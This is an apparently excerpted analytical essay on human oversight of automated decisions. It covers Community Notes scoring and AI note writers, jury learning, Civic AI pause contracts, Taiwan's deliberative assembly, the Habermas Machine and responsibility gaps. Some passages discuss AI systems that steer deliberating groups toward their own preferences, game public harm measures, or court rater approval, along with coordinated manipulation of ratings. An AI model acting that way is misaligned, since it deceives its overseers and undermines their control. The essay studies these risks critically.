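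Participants said that including several groups made the algorithm seem fairer and increased their trust in it. Staff also learned that they had overestimated how much some volunteers cared about travel time. One volunteer still considered the algorithm fair, but trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food. The researchers who built the system conducted the interviews, and the participants were a small group who had volunteered for the study, so their praise is weak evidence of how a wider group would react.

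The people who eat the food had no models of their own. The charity had no contact details for them, and the researchers relied on staff at the recipient organisations to represent them. Those staff may know their clients well, but they also have an interest in receiving more food.

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) applied similar voting to dilemmas facing driverless cars. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests it for AI systems assembled from many contributors' models, but does not build such a voting system.

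### Juries of predicted votes

A social network can't spend several hours interviewing everyone affected by its comment filter. Developers usually pay people to label a set of comments as toxic or harmless, take the majority's label for each comment, and train a classifier on the results. Keeping only the majority's label hides a lot of disagreement. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) used data in which the people labelling a comment disagreed with each other about 36% of the time.

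Their method keeps track of who gave each label and lets the filter's operator decide whose views should count:

1. The operator fills the seats on a jury, usually twelve, by characteristics such as gender, race and political affiliation.
2. The software picks jurors who fit from the 17,280 people who labelled the original comments.
3. It predicts the score each juror would give a new comment, from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), and averages the scores.
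4. It repeats this with 100 different juries of the same make-up and takes the median result. A score of 1 or more counts as toxic.

The operator can also vary the jury with the subject, for example by adding women when a comment concerns women's rights.

Gordon and colleagues asked online community moderators to design juries for an imaginary platform. The share of non-White people was 2.9 times as large in the 16 juries they could analyse as in the original data. On average, a jury's verdict differed from a standard classifier's on 13.6% of comments, which tended to be ones that people disagreed about more.

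The choice of jurors may not explain all of that difference. The standard classifier predicts a single score for everyone, while the jury software predicts each person's score separately. The jury software is more accurate even when the jurors are the same people who labelled the comment. The comparison therefore changed both the jury and the method of prediction. Running the new software with a jury that matched the original data would have separated the two effects.

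These verdicts are also predictions of votes. The software's prediction of one person's score was off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for the standard classifier. The improvement was especially large for Black participants, from 1.12 to 0.65. Gordon and colleagues also compared predictions with real scores that ten people had given 550 comments. The predicted average for those ten was off by 0.27 points, because errors about individuals partly cancel out.

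An error of 0.27 hardly matters for a comment with a score of 3, but it can reverse the verdict on one with a score of 0.9. Averaging also does little to correct mistakes that every juror makes, such as misreading a new insult that didn't appear in the training data.

Unlike real jurors, predicted jurors can't discuss a case, change their minds after hearing an argument, or object to a vote cast in their name. The operator also chooses the jury. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could select racist jurors, or use the jury to avoid blame for an unpopular decision. They recommend publishing the jury's make-up and letting outsiders try different ones. Their software can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse a verdict, which could help someone challenge the removal of a post.

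### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch on Twitter, now X. Contributors write short notes about posts they consider misleading, usually with a source, and other contributors rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A note appears to everyone only if it earns "helpful" status. Originally, 84% of its ratings had to be favourable, which a large enough group of like-minded people could achieve by themselves.

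Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement, which tries to work out why people liked a note. It predicts each rating, counting "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, with the formula

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

- *μ* is a general term for how favourably people rate notes overall.
- *i*ᵤ is the rater's leniency.
- *i*ₙ is the note's quality, meaning the approval that the other terms can't explain.
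- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive if the two match and negative if they clash.

The system finds the numbers that best fit everyone's past ratings, without being told anyone's politics. The resulting viewpoints correspond closely to left and right. A note's score is its quality term, *i*ₙ, and the note appears if the score is high enough.

Suppose *μ* is 0.5 and all raters are equally lenient (*i*ᵤ = 0). Ninety raters are on the left (viewpoint −1) and ten are on the right (viewpoint +1).

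| | Helpful, left | Helpful, right | Share of all ratings | Note's viewpoint | Note's quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note B | 72 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 0 | 0.3 |

For Note A, the formula gives 0.5 + 0 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 for raters on the left and 0.5 + 0 + (1 × −0.5) = 0 for those on the right. Viewpoint explains all of the ratings, so the quality term is 0. Note A would have passed the old 84% rule and Note B would have failed it, but the new formula ranks Note B higher.

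If only people on the left have rated a note, the ratings can't show whether it is good or just matches their views. When the system fits the ratings, it penalises a large quality term more than a large viewpoint term, so it attributes most one-sided support to viewpoint. This is a form of bridging, like the Polis scores behind Anthropic's public constitution, but it places people along a continuous range and doesn't have to divide them into groups. Meta's *Community Notes* page describes a similar requirement that people who have disagreed in the past must agree that a note is helpful.

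### AI writes the drafts

Writing a good note takes research, and there were too few volunteers to do it quickly for every misleading post. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting both people and AI write notes while only people rate them. X admitted the first AI note writer in September 2025. Many people can review each AI note, and it appears on the post only if enough of them with different viewpoints approve it.

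*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports on the use of AI note writers, with figures that mostly cover four weeks in June 2026. Miller, Baxter and colleagues work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company that runs it. The company's own AI writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that earned helpful status. On posts where both it and another writer proposed a note, its note came first 60% of the time. Across all writers, helpful notes per day grew by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived.

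People still write notes. Of the posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% had notes only from people. Miller and colleagues see the first figure as a sign that people were content with the AI's note. But some people may not have seen the post, or may not have bothered to write a note once it had one.

Most AI drafts still fail. About 8% to 10.5% of the posts the company's AI writer wrote notes for ended up with a helpful one, depending on which list of posts it was working from. But it used only 22% of all ratings, because it avoids posts that are unlikely to get enough attention and deletes drafts that are doing badly. It can delete a draft after three ratings if a statistical model predicts with high confidence that the draft will fail. This saves volunteers' time, although it also means the writer deletes many drafts based on a prediction rather than the full scoring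 process.

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) provides better evidence of quality from an independent test. It compared 1,614 notes by the study's own AI writer, which ran from November 2025 to January 2026, with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all gave the AI's notes higher ratings on average. They more often credited the AI with good sources and less often complained of bias or speculation.

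Yet only 13% of the AI's notes earned helpful status, compared with 18% of the human notes. Li and Bakker attribute this largely to timing. Their writer could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, and on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Later notes get fewer ratings, and the formula pulls scores based on few ratings towards zero. When the researchers recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher (0.21 compared with 0.18). The company's writer is faster partly because it has earned access to longer lists, which include posts flagged by fewer users.

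Among ratings that weren't fully favourable, an average of 37% called the AI note unnecessary, compared with 26% for human notes on the same posts. Often the AI had taken a joke or a personal opinion literally and corrected it. A reviewer who checked only the facts would probably have approved some of those notes.

Since February 2026, X has also had its AI model Grok draft "collaborative notes" and revise them in response to contributors' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined 19,146 versions of these notes and found that feedback generally made them more helpful, especially when it challenged a draft's main claim. But the collaborative notes appeared less often than notes written by people or AI alone, largely because too few people took part. They also mostly covered posts that had attracted no other notes, which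 may be harder or less visible cases.

### Missing and late notes

More drafts don't help if nobody rates them. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings to earn helpful status, and Miller and colleagues found that 54% of undecided notes had fewer than that. AI has therefore moved much of the shortage from writing notes to rating them, much as coding agents moved it from writing code to reviewing it.

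Notes are also often late. According to a public comment published by the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, X announced a trial of a new scoring method in November 2025 in response to criticism of slow notes. In June 2026, the typical post was already three hours old when it appeared on the longest list available to AI writers, before anyone had rated a draft note. People can read and share the post in the meantime. A study cited by Miller and colleagues found that reposts fell by 46% once a post had a note, but a note can't affect earlier sharing.

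The company is trying to use volunteers' attention more carefully. By its own figures, a rating on one of its AI writer's notes has a 29% chance of contributing to a helpful note, compared with 17% for notes by the best human writers. The AI writer chooses which posts to cover and deletes weak drafts, so this doesn't show that it writes better notes, but rating its notes may still be a good use of volunteers' time. This kind of collective review suits decisions that can wait for ten people to review them, or that someone can correct later, but it would be far too slow when an AI agent is about to delete a database.

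### Coordinated raters

Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a note that refuted a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and earned helpful status in about three hours. An account called Shadow of Ezra then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and about a day later the note had lost its status. Researchers at Columbia's Tow Center found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another. The account was clearly trying to get the note removed, but the timing doesn't prove that its subscribers caused the change, since early ratings can be unrepresentative.

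The formula protects better against promoting a bad note than against blocking a good one, because each group has something like a veto, as with Polis. In the earlier example, the 90 raters on the left couldn't get Note A published without support from the right. But if all ten raters on the right had approved Note A, its quality would have been 0.5, and their rejection reduced it to zero.

An attacker could also promote a note by running accounts that imitate different viewpoints for months and then vote together. X makes this more expensive by requiring participants to verify a phone number. It also publishes the ratings and the scoring code, so outsiders can look for suspicious patterns, which they can't do with a company's private review team. But they would usually find an attack only after it had worked.

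The food algorithm is harder to manipulate in this way. A participant could give false answers to favour one organisation, but the resulting model would vote on every future donation, with effects that are difficult to foresee. Lee and colleagues think this makes strategic answers almost useless, though they haven't tested it. A recipient organisation might still benefit a little each time by exaggerating how much its own characteristics, such as its size, mattered.

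### Models that go out of date

A model of someone's views starts out imperfect and can become less accurate as those views change. Fourteen participants in the food project answered 50 new questions to test their models. The models matched their answers about 83% of the time on average, ranging from 56%, barely better than guessing, to 94%. Participants also changed their minds during the study, and 13 of them answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain their models. A model built in 2018 would not reflect changes in its owner's priorities during the pandemic.

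Jury learning has the same weakness, and its jurors have less opportunity to correct it because they labelled only once. Community Notes relies on current ratings, but it infers each rater's viewpoint from older ones, and the company trains its AI writer on notes that people liked in the past.

The obvious remedy is to keep asking people for their judgments. Lee and colleagues considered an online system in which participants could join or update their models at any time. An operator could also send a random sample of real cases each month to the people whose judgments the models predict, compare their votes with the predictions, and retrain the models when the gap widens. This would take far fewer votes than asking them to judge every case. But participants would have to stay in touch, and only 15 of the original participants completed every session of the food project.

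### Agreement and truth

The Community Notes formula would reward a false note that people with opposing politics found convincing, and it would withhold an accurate note that offended one side. AI writers could make the problem of false but convincing notes worse. X allows them to publish more notes per day if raters like their work, so their developers have a reason to design them to win raters' approval. Raters will often approve of accuracy and good sources, but they could also approve of a confident tone.

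The available evidence on published notes is reassuring. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which 97% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were judged entirely accurate. In survey experiments by Wojcik and colleagues, notes chosen by the formula made people less likely to agree with misleading claims. But the vaccine study predates AI writers and covers a subject with plenty of authoritative sources. The accuracy of published notes also doesn't show how many accurate ones never appeared. De and colleagues cite research showing that notes tend to cover topics that are easier to check, so the most contested claims may be the least likely to get one.

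None of these figures measures how often groups catch false notes drafted by AI. Measuring that would require planting false but plausible notes, preferably on a copy of the system so that they don't mislead the public.

Agreement is a better basis for decisions that depend mainly on values than for factual claims. No expert can look up how many extra miles a volunteer should drive to reach a poorer neighbourhood, so the decision has to rest mostly on the views of the people involved. Whether a comment is toxic is also partly a question of values. For factual claims, a group's approval is useful evidence, but someone still needs to check a sample of the results against the sources.

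## Putting AI to work inside a community's own decisions

On Community Notes, AI drafts notes faster than volunteers can rate them. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister and now its cyber ambassador, wants to reverse this kind of arrangement. Tang compares a human in the loop of AI to a hamster in a wheel, which gets exercise but doesn't steer or get anywhere. Tang would instead put AI "in the loop of humanity", where a group that already makes decisions together uses AI to help and the AI works at the group's pace. Tang argues that people can't speed up to match a machine, and have no more reason to try than to race a motorcycle on foot when they could ride it.

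The slogan exaggerates the change, since Tang also asks for people "in the loop at every level" in *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The difference is that the people a system affects decide what it may do and when it must stop, before anyone has to review a decision.

### A small system with a contract

Tang and Caroline Green, a researcher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, call their design Civic AI. It draws on the political theorist Joan Tronto's ethics of care, which starts from people's needs and relationships. The Institute's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* presents the design as a complement to technical safety work.

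The basic unit is a small AI system called a kami, after the Shinto spirits that each belong to one place, such as a river. As Tang describes it, a kami can run on an ordinary laptop and keep its memory and sources there, and its community retires it when it is no longer needed. According to the project's website, Civic AI, communities govern and inspect these systems and can shut them down.

Each important system has an "engagement contract", a public document of about a page. Combining the project's pages on responsibility, responsiveness and symbiosis, the process runs as follows:

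1. An assembly of affected people sets the limits. It decides what the system is for, which rights it must respect and which harms are most serious. The organisation must adopt the assembly's recommendations or publish its reasons for departing from them.
2. Within those limits, the system acts at machine speed, and nobody approves each decision.
3. The contract lists conditions for pausing the system or returning to an earlier rule. A named official, an independent board or a large enough group of affected people can invoke them.
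4. Anyone can appeal. Urgent cases get an answer within 48 hours, ordinary ones within seven days and complex ones within 30. For the most serious harms, the organisation sets aside money for compensation beforehand.
5. The system has an end date and a cap on its computing resources. It can't take on new tasks without fresh permission.

Tang and Green illustrate this with an imaginary bot that pays flood relief. Its contract requires a pause if the bot refuses more than 25% of claims in any district. The refusal rate in one district reaches 31% in a day, and those refused include a woman who has no paper lease. The board pauses the bot and restores an older rule about proof of residence, while emergency payments continue.

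People are on the loop here, since the bot acts unless somebody stops it. But the contract gives them guidance on what to watch for and the authority to intervene, both of which Polish job counsellors lacked.

### The benefits office under such a contract

If the benefits office that decides 10,000 claims a month adopted this design, it might invite claimants, other residents and staff to an assembly. The assembly might let the system decide ordinary claims alone and reserve those involving a possible eviction for a person. It would also have to choose what triggers a pause, which is harder than it appears in the flood story.

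Suppose the office serves 23 districts, makes about 100 decisions a week in each, and correctly refuses 20% of claims. If the weekly limit on refusals is 25%, a given district would exceed it by chance in about 9% of weeks. At least one of the 23 would exceed it in almost 90% of weeks, so the office would keep pausing a system that was working normally.

A limit of 35% would reduce false alarms to roughly one every six years. But if a faulty rule raised refusals in one district from 20% to 28%, that district would exceed the limit in only about one week in 20. If refusals were counted over four weeks instead, a 25% limit would catch the faulty rule about nine times in ten, and each district would have a false alarm in under 1% of four-week periods. However, families would wait a month for anyone to notice the problem.

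Any limit on refusals would miss errors spread evenly across the caseload. If 2% of decisions are always wrong, the refusal rate does not change. Errors confined to a small group would also be very hard to detect this way. In the earlier example, the system got 30 foster carers' claims wrong each month, which would add at most one refusal per district every three weeks or so.

Tang and Green propose letting affected people write tests for the system. In the flood story, speakers of one language report that the bot has mistranslated the rules on proof. The organisation pays community partners to turn the complaint into a test. The bot fails, and the city then sends claims with uncertain translations to bilingual staff. Foster carers could likewise supply example claims for the office to run before every update. This design brings back human review for cases where a group has shown a need for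 it.

A pause also requires a fallback. If deciding a claim from scratch takes an hour, 10,000 claims would occupy about 67 full-time employees, and an office that has automated the work is unlikely to have kept them. Tang told a Canadian Senate committee in *A Good Enough Ancestor* (2026) that it must be possible to pause or retire a system without disrupting essential services. For a benefits office, that probably means paying claimants provisionally during a pause. The office could correct those payments later, although recovering money from a poor family that has already spent it may harm the family.

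Compensation would also weaken the office's financial reason to drop worthwhile reviews. If the contract required the office to pay for the full harm of a wrong decision, it would be better off financially keeping any review whose overall benefits outweighed its costs.

### Taiwan's assembly on AI and false information

Tang's main evidence comes from Taiwan, where fraudsters flooded social media with fake advertisements in early 2024. Many showed AI-generated versions of well-known people, such as Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang, recommending investments. The government wanted to stop the advertisements without censoring the internet.

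On 23 March 2024, the digital ministry held an online assembly with a Taiwanese university and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Its official subject, which was broader than scams, was how large platforms should use AI to protect "information integrity" and whether to rely on self-regulation or government supervision.

The Ministry of Digital Affairs says in its report on the *"Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity" Citizens' Deliberative Assembly* that it texted 200,000 random phone numbers and received 1,760 valid replies, a response rate of under 1%. The organisers chose people from these respondents to match the population by gender, age and region, and separately recruited some digital professionals. In total, 447 people took part in 44 groups of about ten, 12 of which consisted of digital professionals. Liu (2024) records in *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance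 Information Integrity* that 436 stayed throughout and completed surveys before and after.

According to the ministry's figures, participants did not mirror the population by education or occupation, although Tang has written that they did so on these traits as well. About 88% had a college degree or higher, and 93% needed a computer or the internet for work, compared with 54% of Taiwan's workforce. People without those advantages may be more exposed to online fraud, so it matters that they were underrepresented.

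**What the AI did.** Software on Stanford's platform managed speaking turns, prompted quiet members to speak, screened out inappropriate language and produced live transcripts. Participants watched short videos, discussed policy options that the organisers had prepared, and chose questions for a panel of experts. Civic AI reports that language models also combined the groups' proposals in real time, but the ministry's report doesn't mention this.

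Participants gave the platform 8.1 out of 10 for equal participation and 7.6 for ensuring that groups considered opposing views. These are good scores, but every group in the assembly used the software. With no human-led groups for comparison, it's impossible to tell how much the AI contributed.

In a talk at Oxford, Tang said that 85% of participants endorsed a core bundle of recommendations and the rest could live with it. The ministry reports support for individual proposals, not for a bundle. The "before" figures below are calculated from the changes it reports.

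| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| The government should bear primary responsibility | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| The government should impose heavy fines on platforms that misuse AI | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| The government should suspend AI systems that violate standards | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| Platforms should disclose their algorithms | 83.1% | 55.6% |

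Around 85% of participants supported these measures, but large majorities had already favoured them before the assembly, and discussion made people slightly more cautious. Most participants also wanted both the platforms and the government to have *primary* responsibility, so the poll didn't settle the main question of the day. The sharp drop in support for disclosing algorithms is better evidence that people reconsidered their views, whether because of other participants' arguments or the experts'.

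Tang lists three measures that came out of the assembly: making platforms jointly liable for losses, verifying advertisers' identities, and slowing connections to platforms that refuse to comply. None appears among the survey results in the ministry's report. Participants may have raised them in discussion, but the 85% figure doesn't show support for these measures.

Tang told the AI Now Institute that the government published legal drafts in May and parliament passed them all in July. The Ministry of Digital Affairs dates the passage of the Anti-Fraud Act to 16 July 2024, 115 days after the assembly. The Act covers Google, YouTube, Line, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. These platforms must verify who their advertisers are, draw up fraud prevention plans and publish transparency reports, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The ministry has since fined Meta NT$50,000 (roughly US$1,600) for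 each of two advertisements that didn't disclose who was behind them.

The ministry's report says the assembly's findings correspond to a draft the cabinet had recently proposed. This suggests that the assembly showed public support for a law already in preparation, rather than prompting it. The assembly may still have made the law easier to pass. Tang reports that parliament supported the bill unanimously, which would be unusual for one that imposes new duties on some of the world's largest companies.

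### Did the scams fall by 94%?

Tang's 94% figure refers to advertisements that impersonate someone, not scams in general. Official data support a fall of about that size. According to the Taipei Times, the digital ministry counted more than 30,000 fake celebrity advertisements a week in May 2024 and fewer than 1,000 a week by June 2025, a drop of about 97%. Taiwan News reports a later ministry figure of 98%, but it is measured from the worst week of 2024, which makes the fall look larger.

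But the advertisements haven't disappeared, although Tang has said that they were "gone" by 2025. Police data in the Taipei Times show that Meta removed 26,074 scam advertisements in the second quarter of that year, about 2,000 a week. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (2026) reports that Meta proactively removed 10.9 million in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026. The two counts evidently measure different things, and neither shows how many undetected advertisements reached people.

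Fewer advertisements also don't mean an equal fall in fraud. TVBS News reports that scams other than investment scams fell 20%, from 314 to 250 cases a day. That drop isn't a direct test of the advertising rules, because fraudsters have other ways to reach people, and many of these cases presumably began with a phone call or message.

The ministry attributes the fall in fake celebrity advertisements to AI scanning, though the law probably helped too. Civic AI cites a Reuters investigation that found Meta rerouted such advertisements to nearby countries without the same rules. If so, the rerouting harmed those countries, but it is fairly good evidence that the rules worked in Taiwan. The evidence that the assembly itself reduced the advertisements is much weaker, because the government was already drafting a law and scanning for fakes.

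### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested a more ambitious role for AI, in which it writes a group's joint position. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues describe the system in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public debate. It works with groups of about five people:

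1. Each person privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner.
4. Members read the winning statement and write criticisms of it.
5. The language model uses the criticisms to write new drafts, and the system selects a revised statement in the same way.

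For comparison, the researchers asked one participant in each group to mediate and write statements from the same material. Group members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and rated its statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. After the process, members' views had often moved closer together. The results were similar in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population.

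The 56% is a modest lead over untrained volunteers, so it doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional mediator. The machine's larger advantage may be speed, since it can draft statements for hundreds of groups at once. The British assembly is a useful replication, but the same team ran it with the same system.

The participants also never talked to each other, but only wrote to the machine and read what it wrote back. This avoids problems such as a loud member dominating the room, but it leaves out much of what people value in a meeting. Tang told the Oxford audience that the grief, distrust and eventual trust among Taiwan's participants were the deliberation itself, not a side effect of it. The machine also doesn't check facts, so it could turn a mistake everyone shares into a well-written joint statement.

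### Whether the drafter steers the group

A voting rule can only select from the statements that have been written. If the language model tends to leave out radical proposals, or makes one side's case more fluently, members will choose among drafts that already lean in one direction. They might not notice, since each draft could be a fair summary of what someone said. Plex, an AI safety researcher who debated Tang, raises a more serious version of this concern in a published dialogue: an AI with its own preferences could feed people information that leads them to ask for what it wants.

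Tessler and colleagues partly answer this concern. Members can criticise a draft, and an analysis of the texts found that successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority. This is reassuring about minorities within the group, but less so about a slant that affects every draft, because members can only object to an omission if they think of it themselves. In Taiwan, Tang's safeguard was to use the AI only as a facilitator and to require a participant to persuade the other nine people in the group before an idea went further. That limited the software's influence, but the organisers still wrote the briefing and the policy options.

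A group could protect itself by having models from two developers write drafts, letting members submit their own, and publishing the original opinions so that outsiders can check what the drafts left out. These precautions cost little compared with the assembly. They wouldn't help much if the models shared a slant, which is quite possible when developers train them on similar data.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

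Some systems let AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. Tang's Oxford talk describes Habermolt, a platform where people teach an agent their views and limits, and the agents then negotiate. In one exercise with hundreds of agents, 85% converged on aligning AI through democratic processes rather than fixed values. This is weak evidence of public opinion, since people who train an agent for such a platform are not a random sample. The same talk also warns that leaving decisions to AI is like sending a robot to the gym and expecting to get stronger yourself, which is in tension with having agents negotiate for people.

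Giving everyone a personal agent could also lead to worse decisions for the group. An agent that serves one person has a reason to take more of a shared resource, whereas one that serves everybody can consider what is left for others.

This is an argument for Tang and Green's idea of one system for a community, at least where its members depend on a common budget or water supply. But if everything goes through one agent, any bias in that agent does more damage. Somebody also has to tell the agent how to divide the resource, and members may disagree about that.

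### Speed

Tang and Green argue that only the limits on AI need slow deliberation, in response to the objection that public deliberation takes months while AI changes in weeks. They compare this to a democracy, where the constitution changes slowly, legislation moves faster and executive action is faster still. An assembly sets the terms on which the organisation may adopt new models, rather than approving each one. They add that the principles from Taiwan's assembly have lasted through several generations of models without revision.

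This works well for the benefits office, where the system can decide thousands of claims between meetings, but less well when something happens that the limits didn't anticipate. Taiwan went from assembly to law in 115 days, which was fast for a parliament, but the office would make almost 38,000 decisions in that time. Protection in the meantime depends on the pause triggers, which respond only to problems somebody thought to measure. A standing panel that could meet within days would help, and Tang and Green want deliberation to be permanent infrastructure rather than a one-off event.

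They also argue that AI will speed up deliberation, and cite X's collaborative notes. That example is weaker than it sounds, because too few people have taken part in those notes. Although AI can summarise people's views very quickly, it doesn't give them more time to form those views.

### Whether Taiwan is a special case

Taiwan is small and well connected, and it has practised digital democracy for a decade. Tang and Green concede that it is a favourable case and that nobody should copy its exact model. They argue that the mechanisms can still transfer, and note that public trust in the government was only 9% in 2014, before much of this work began.

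Their examples from elsewhere are encouraging but limited. California used AI to help thousands of Los Angeles residents shape wildfire recovery plans, and a later exercise with more than 1,400 state employees produced over 2,600 ideas for making government more efficient. In Japan, the engineer Takahiro Anno crowdsourced an election platform with an AI version of himself that took suggestions by phone. These cases show that people will take part, but counting ideas doesn't show whether the resulting decisions were better or whether an ordinary consultation would have produced the same ideas.

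The subject may have mattered more than the country. Hardly anyone defends fraudulent advertisements, and the new rules mainly burdened foreign companies, which had no seat in the assembly. An assembly on how a benefits office should divide limited money would be a much harder test, in Taiwan or anywhere else, because some of the people seeking that money might be members.

### Organised members

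Choosing an assembly by lottery makes it hard for an organised group to fill it with supporters. But anyone can appeal, help write the community's tests or request a pause, and a landlords' association or a political campaign could use these powers to disrupt a system it disliked.

Tang and Green's defences include checking that people who request a pause are affected, limiting how many appeals each community can file in a given period, and having civil society partners review proposed tests. They would also measure whether people who lost a decision still accept the process as fair, which supporters of the winning side can't easily fake. If these defences fail, a community can leave and take its data with it.

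Some of these defences have drawbacks. In the flood story, a surge of appeals from one language community revealed the mistranslation, and a limit on appeals from each community would have slowed that warning. Partners who can reject tests gain power over which complaints count. The right to exit offers the least protection to people who depend most on a system, since a claimant can't leave the only office that pays benefits.

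### Less restrained competitors

Plex's main objection is that small, limited systems will lose to systems without such limits. A company that lets its AI pursue profit more freely will gain money and influence, and can use both to pull further ahead. Plex also doubts that a powerful system would stay limited, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more capability and influence. The limits could erode without any single act of defiance, as millions of people each hand over slightly more of their judgment because it is convenient, and rivals would find it easier to hide what they were doing than others would to detect it.

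Tang replies with the example of Freon, a refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer. Governments agreed to phase out such chemicals before industry had good replacements at scale, and the deadline forced companies to develop them. Plex answers that nobody has ever held back a technology of AI's economic and strategic importance. Tang also proposes public measures of harm, such as how much a platform polarises its users, so everyone can see when a system starts to diverge from what people want. Plex thinks these would help for a while, until a capable enough AI learned to make the measures look good while people's real situation got worse.

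The two end up closer than they began. Tang agrees that a community needs some way to punish rule-breakers, or those who put nothing into caring for others will win. Plex still expects that powerful AI will require a general theory of alignment, but endorses Tang's work because better coordination could help people find one, or agree to stop. On their website, Tang and Green describe the design as partial protection, not a guarantee.

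*Inside the Kami* also makes a technical argument that specialised systems are better as well as safer, partly because of a theorem that no single algorithm is best at every kind of problem. The theorem is true but gives this claim little support, because it treats all conceivable problems alike, while real problems have a lot in common. The most capable AI models today are general-purpose.

This objection is weaker for the benefits office. The office has no rival that could take its claimants, and when it buys a system, it can use the contract to set limits, require inspection and reserve the right to shut the system down. Tang and Green want governments to use their purchasing power this way. A tight budget is the likelier threat. A vendor's general-purpose system may be cheaper and more accurate than anything the community could run on its own laptop, and the office would then have to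 justify paying more for a system that its claimants can inspect and switch off.

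## Who answers for a decision, and who has a right to make it

If a benefits office uses an AI system, claimants could object that nobody answers for its mistakes, or that the people it affects had no say in it. Making the system cheaper or more accurate would not resolve either objection.

A reviewer who has ten seconds per case could get through the office's 10,000 monthly drafts in about 28 hours. Ten seconds is enough to read roughly 40 words, so the reviewer sees a name, a proposed decision and perhaps a line of reasons. If 2% of the drafts are wrong and the reviewer catches 14% of those, 172 wrong decisions go out each month under the reviewer's name.

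### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control. To have control, they must know the relevant facts, be free to decide, and have alternatives to choose from. With an ordinary machine, the manual determines who has that control. It describes what the machine will do, and the operator accepts responsibility by using the machine as described. Someone who burns their house down with a candle that works normally is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

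This arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning after it is sold. Matthias imagines lifts that adapt to the traffic in an office tower and one day leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the software would learn. Because the software learns by trial and error, some mistakes are part of its normal operation. Nobody had enough control to deserve the blame, and Matthias calls this a responsibility gap.

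Matthias discusses a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. He rejects the idea of having an expert check every result and take responsibility for it, because nobody would need the machine if an expert were available for every diagnosis. The benefits office is in a similar position, since it bought its system to avoid spending an hour of staff time on each claim. A reviewer who has ten seconds doesn't know the facts of the case, so by Matthias's test they aren't responsible for the decision, even though they signed it.

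The gap is probably narrower than Matthias suggests, though. The office's managers can't predict which claims the system will get wrong, but they can find out that about 2% will be wrong and that a ten-second check will miss most of them. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they don't guarantee anything about a particular decision. But people often answer for known risks. An employer who removes the guard from a saw is responsible for the resulting injury, even without knowing which worker would get hurt. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be to blame for selling lifts that learn without a proper warning. The managers can likewise answer for choosing the system and giving its reviewer so little time.

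A claimant who has lost a month's income may care more about compensation than blame. Matthias points out that societies already use taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that were nobody's fault.

### Meaningful human control

In debates about autonomous weapons, many governments agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, without agreeing on what the phrase meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that being in the loop isn't enough, because a person's whole role might be to press a button when a light comes on. Their definition has two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

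Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The system includes the staff and their screens as well as the software. One can test for tracking by asking what would have happened if the facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs by detecting snow in the background. Its answers were right, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

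Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but think only the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Then nobody meets the condition, and there is a responsibility gap.

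A ten-second review fails both tests. Suppose a claimant encloses a letter explaining that her partner has just moved out, which entitles her to more money. If the software can't use the letter and the reviewer has no time to read it, she will get the same decision as if she had never written it. The process fails the tracking test because it doesn't respond to a reason that the office's own rules treat as relevant. It fails the tracing test because the reviewer knows who will get the blame but doesn't know when the software goes wrong. The vendor's engineers do know when it goes wrong, but they consider the decisions to be the office's.

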